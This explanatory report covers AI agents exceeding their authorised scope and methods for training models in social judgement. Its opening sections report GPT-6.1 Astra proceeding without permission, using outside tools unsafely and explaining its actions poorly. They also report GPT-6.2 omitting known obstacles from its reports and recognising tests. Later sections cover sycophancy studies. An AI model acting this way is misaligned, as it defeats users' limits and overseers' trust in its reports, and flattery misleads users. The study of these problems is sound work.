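OpenAI said its models were getting better at staying within their authorised scope. When it introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a new test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

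Even if that zero came from a hundred trials, it would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and only for tasks like those tested. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

Another test of the same two models had the opposite result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in simulations. Astra's greater skill may account for part of the difference, since a weaker model could try the same attack and fail. Even so, a company that had seen only OpenAI's result would have trusted the new model too much.

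OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was more capable at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or turned to outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

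The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between the two. In the case of the sold-out flight, an agent that gives up at the first error message is lazy, but one that never gives up may end up accessing the airline's database. An agent can avoid both problems, as a good travel agent would, by trying another airline or asking about the next day. But to do that, it has to know which obstacles it may work around and which mean it should stop.

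The case shows that a new version can be more capable but less dependable. A company that had tested GPT-6 Astra on its own work couldn't have assumed that GPT-6.1 would respect the same limits. However, the evidence comes from one company's internal tests of one model, and the press reports include no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was. OpenAI also deserves credit for finding the problem before the public release.

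The decline was apparently reversible. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model acts as people intend), especially on agents' work. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That makes oversteps harder to catch, because a user who isn't told that the flight was sold out has no reason to ask how the agent got the seat.

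GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi thinks this is making tests more misleading, and that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores can't show whether he is right. Records of how often the agents overstep in ordinary use would be better evidence, if they came from software logs rather than the agents' own reports.

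## Training models to read social context

Suppose a company finds in its logs that its agent keeps doing more than users want. The company can restrict the agent, but it may also want to train the model to read requests better. Social skill is harder to reward than mathematics, partly because the feedback can arrive late. A remark to a grieving colleague may seem fine at the time and turn out a month later to have hurt. Several different remarks might also have been equally kind, and people asked to pick the best may disagree.

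Human judgement is also expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on annotators for 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 a vote. Developers therefore often use another language model to score replies, which leaves open whether people would notice the improvement. Wang and colleagues also discarded comparisons on which all three annotators disagreed. That makes sense for a ranking, but a model that learned only from the remaining cases would get no practice with situations that divide people.

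### Credit for each remark

A negotiation can succeed despite a clumsy remark or because of a misleading one. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much each remark contributed to the outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on SOTOPIA, the role-play test in which each character has a hidden goal.

GPT-4o first played both characters. Once a conversation was over, a language model read all of it and rated each remark's contribution from 0 to 1. The reward for a remark was

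reward = score for the whole conversation × contribution of the remark.

If a conversation scored 9 out of 10 and a question about the chair's history contributed two thirds of that score, the question earned 6 points. In a conversation that scored 3, the same contribution would have earned 2. The researchers calculated these points separately for reaching the goal, building the relationship and learning something new, put the three on the same scale and averaged them. A second model learned to predict each reply's reward from the conversation up to that point, so it could score new replies during training.

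Training worked much better when the judge rated each remark knowing how the conversation ended. On SOTOPIA's hard scenes, the model trained this way scored 7.81 out of 10 for reaching its goal. When the judge couldn't see the ending, the score was 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 that Qwen achieved by imitating GPT-4o's conversations. Giving every remark the full score of its conversation produced the lowest result, 5.61.

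Rewarding only the relationship improved goal scores about as much as rewarding only the goal did (7.24 and 7.21). A good relationship with the other character seems to help a player reach its goal, at least in these scenes.

The gains held up with five different models as partners and five as judges. They were smaller when people did the judging.

| Training method | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
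| --- | --- | --- |
| An earlier method, SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and learning | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human ratings showed about half as much improvement over the earlier method as GPT-4o's ratings did. Rewarding three things instead of one raised the human ratings by only 0.09 points, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had also supplied the training scores, so the model may have partly learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly.

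All of this took place within SOTOPIA, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of situations. The three rewards also leave out SOTOPIA's scores for keeping secrets and following social rules. Yu and colleagues report that the model stayed safe in separate checks, but a developer who used this method for real negotiations would want to add a penalty for misleading people.

### Rewarding what a reply leads to

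A clarifying question gets a low score if a judge looks only at the next reply, because it doesn't yet give the user anything. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scored a reply by how the conversation went afterwards. A language model played the user and continued the conversation from that reply several times, for a couple of turns each. Each conversation's score combined task success, a length penalty and a judge's rating of how engaging the exchange was, and the reply's reward was the average of these scores.

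In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote the program at once, but also converted everything to lower case and removed common words without being asked. The trained model first asked which way of splitting the user preferred and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the untrained model's reply higher, but the reward based on later turns was higher for the trained model's questions, which led to a correct program.

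The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, improved from a low base on the tasks it was trained on. Its success rate in conversations about mathematics problems rose from 11% to 16.5%. Wu and colleagues then took a version trained only on programming and asked it questions about passages of text, some of them ambiguous.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered when the question was clear |
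| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama before training | 16% | 90% |
| Llama after training | 53% | 72% |

The model's habit of asking clarifying questions carried over to a new kind of task, but the model also asked more needless ones. If a needless question is as bad as a missed ambiguity, the trained model does better only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous. If a needless question is a tenth as bad, about 5% is enough. The training may therefore be more useful for an assistant that edits contracts than for one that answers simple questions about opening hours.

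This study also has the best evidence from real users. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants, without knowing which. People who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who worked with the original Llama and took 10.4% less time. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given. The participants rated their own documents, so it would be useful to know whether other readers also thought the writing was better.

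### Lessons built from a model's mistakes

*ZenGen* (2026) connects a test of social intelligence to a training method. The test, SoMBench, has 3,481 questions in Chinese about 284 situations, covering what people think and feel, how they deal with each other, and social norms. Fifteen students with a background in psychology checked the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the 20 models tested, at 72%.

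That score of 72% partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. About half are rewritten versions of earlier ones, and the researchers favoured rewrites that models got wrong, so the score doesn't estimate how often Claude would understand an ordinary social situation. Models also averaged 94% when they had to pick one answer but only 56% when they had to find all the right ones, which suggests that they often notice one important cue and miss others.

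To train a model, the researchers ask it each social question several times and group its mistakes by the ability involved. A stronger model looks for a weakness that the mistakes share, such as forgetting that a character was out of the room, and writes new stories that require the same ability. Software and other models then remove or repair questions that are too easy, have no clear answer or can be answered without reading the story. The first model trains on the remaining questions, and the cycle repeats.

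The model is rewarded partly for a right answer and partly for its reasoning. A judge model checks the reasoning against a list of criteria for each question, which might include whether the character could have seen what happened and whether the stated cause fits the emotion. The reasoning score is the weighted share of criteria met. This is meant to stop a model from getting full reward for a lucky guess.

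The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen model and tested them on SoMBench and four public tests.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Average before | Average after | Gain on EmoBench (emotions) | Gain on SoMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 64.9% | 72.6% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| 14 | 69.2% | 74.0% | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 75.5% | 79.8% | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 70.3% | 76.3% | 14.6 | 4.3 |

The 27-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, which averaged 78.4%. But much of the improvement came from questions about emotions, and the gains on the broader SoMBench were modest. Scores on negotiation, trust and deception, and group dynamics improved little, and some fell. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model's negotiation score dropped from 64.4% to 62.4% in the second stage of training.

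It isn't clear how far the gains would carry over to new situations. The researchers didn't reuse questions from the public tests, but some of their training material copied those tests' format and the kind of reasoning they require. Each model answered each question once, so the results don't show whether the models became more consistent. Nobody talked to the trained models, and a language model graded the open-ended answers. The researchers acknowledge that their method works best when they can divide social reasoning into labelled abilities and test it in controlled situations. They want future training to cover norms that change with role and culture, and longer episodes in which people revise their beliefs as events unfold.

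### Teaching privacy norms

Privacy is easier to train for, because a judge can check whether a particular fact appears in a message. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model on only about 700 artificial examples. The model reasons about who is sharing what with whom before it writes, and reinforcement learning rewards messages that include what the task needs and leave out what doesn't belong.

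On PrivacyLens, a human-annotated test not used in training, the leak rate fell by up to 40%. This is evidence that the training transfers, though 40% was the best result, not the typical one. If the reduction is proportional, a model that leaked in 30% of cases would still leak in 18%. The test also doesn't measure how people would react if the assistant were handling their own email.

Such a small number of examples may be enough because the model has little to learn. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which describes what seems to be the same method, assumes that language models have already learned a lot about which information is sensitive. If so, training mainly gets the model to use that knowledge when it writes. This fits the earlier finding that models were better at answering questions about privacy than at protecting it.

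*Context Reasoner* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve compliance with privacy and safety law. Legal compliance is easier to reward than everyday tact because its rules are clearer, but the law covers fewer situations. A colleague might feel betrayed if an assistant mentioned her chemotherapy to a client, even if no law forbade it.

### When approval teaches flattery

A developer could avoid artificial judges by training on what users like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model was sycophantic. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

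Suppose people who describe a quarrel give 9 out of 10 to a reply that takes their side, and 6 to one that correctly tells them to apologise. Training on those ratings favours taking the user's side, whoever was at fault. Better social understanding could make the problem worse, because a model that can predict what someone wants to hear can flatter them more effectively.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured what the researchers call social sycophancy, or protecting a user's self-image too much. They compared how 11 models and people responded to requests for advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where writers ask whether they behaved badly. The models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. When the researchers presented the same moral conflict from each side, the models in 48% of cases told both parties that they weren't in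 the wrong.

Some of what Cheng and colleagues count as sycophancy, such as acknowledging how someone feels, can be good advice. Siding with both parties is harder to defend, because the model's verdict then depends on who is asking. They also found that the preference data developers use for training rewarded this kind of sycophancy.

Sycophancy also affects users. In another 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and other colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that measured social skill by satisfaction or repeat visits would therefore count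 sycophancy as an improvement.

CollabLLM's satisfaction scores should be read with the same caution, although its users' comments are reassuring. One user complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while others praised the trained one for raising things they hadn't thought of.

### Examples and written guidance

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is mostly about character and judgement. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, and someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed.

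Anthropic prefers judgement to rules partly because training a model to follow a narrow rule can affect its behaviour more broadly. If a model were trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentioned their feelings, even when it wouldn't help them, the model might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people.

OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. It ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, the developer or the user, and illustrates many of its rules with examples of good and bad replies. But it overlaps a good deal with Anthropic's constitution, which includes some absolute prohibitions. OpenAI also wants models to consider the intention behind a request and avoid flattery. Anthropic also uses its constitution to produce training examples, so an AI developer can use both guidance and examples.

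Neither company seems to have published a controlled test of whether its document helps a model read social context. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same number of examples and use the document for only one of them. OpenAI had its Model Spec when it developed GPT-6.1 Astra, which still overstepped its users' limits, so a written standard isn't enough on its own.

CollabLLM has the nearest published comparison, between training a model and giving it a written instruction to ask questions. The original Llama succeeded on 9.3% of programming tasks, compared with 11% with the instruction and 13% after training. With real users, the trained model took 15.6% less time than the instructed one, which tended to repeat its questions. But testing a short instruction on a small model is a poor substitute for testing a long document that a company uses throughout training.

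### What a model has to be given

Some failures that look like poor social understanding come from missing information, and more training won't fix those. Even a model that interprets social context well can't take into account that a user's brother stopped speaking to him last year unless someone tells it. A new employee with excellent social skills would have the same problem.

*ZenGen* also tests having the harness supply some of this information without changing the model. The system, Actio, can keep notes on what each character knows and believes, look up social norms, and suggest ways of reasoning, including lessons from earlier cases. It raised scores for 14 of 15 combinations of model and test, with an average gain of 3.7 percentage points across all 15.

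The notes helped most with complicated questions and little with simple ones. They raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy by about 14 to 16 points on questions about what one person thinks another thinks a third believes, and on questions one level deeper. Mistakes in the notes could lead to wrong answers. Norms can also cause errors if a model applies a general rule and ignores what a particular person knows or feels. Using all the supports together was best or tied for best in only eight of the 15 combinations.

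These were notes on short stories, whereas an assistant might need to remember years of a working relationship. It would have to record when it learned something and from whom, because preferences change and people share things in confidence. An assistant that remembers someone's chemotherapy but not who is allowed to know about it could do more harm than one that remembers nothing. Users would also need a way to correct what the assistant remembers.

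Information about roles is often easier to give a model. "Send me the salary file" may be a normal request from the head of payroll and an alarming one from a supplier. A company usually has records of who does what and who may see which files, so the harness can look up the sender's role and permissions, and the model doesn't have to infer them from the tone of an email.

Training a model to ask good questions doesn't help if the model runs overnight with nobody to answer and no way to set the task aside. The model also needs to remember what users tell it, because people resent repeating themselves, as some of CollabLLM's users did.

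### How to tell whether training worked

A sound test would use kinds of situation that the training left out. A model trained on bargaining and office disputes might be tested on situations in a hospital ward or a family planning a funeral. Other researchers should write the test situations after training ends, so that the model can't have been trained on them or their format.

The test should involve real people, and testers should ask both sides how it went, immediately and again some weeks later. The second round matters because flattery can feel helpful at first. Some situations should require unwelcome advice, and in some quarrels each side should talk to the model separately. Other situations should be completely clear, to catch a model that has only learned to ask more questions.

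Participants and judges should come from several countries, and evaluators should report the results for each country separately. An average could hide that a model improved in the United States but got worse in Algeria. If judges from the same place disagree about a situation, a good reply may recognise the disagreement, so evaluators shouldn't simply discard the case.

Evaluators should also run each situation repeatedly and report pass^8 next to the average, because training could improve a model's best replies and leave its worst ones unchanged. They should compare the model before and after training, each with and without memory and information about roles. If the untrained model did as well as the trained one when given memory and role information, the company could skip the training.

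Such a test would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in the share of conversations that go well, researchers would need about 1,250 separate conversations with each version of the model. Comparing two versions in one country, with three judgements of each conversation, would cost about $56,000 at the price Wang and colleagues paid per vote. The real cost would probably be higher, because their annotators judged only a single reply rather than a whole conversation.
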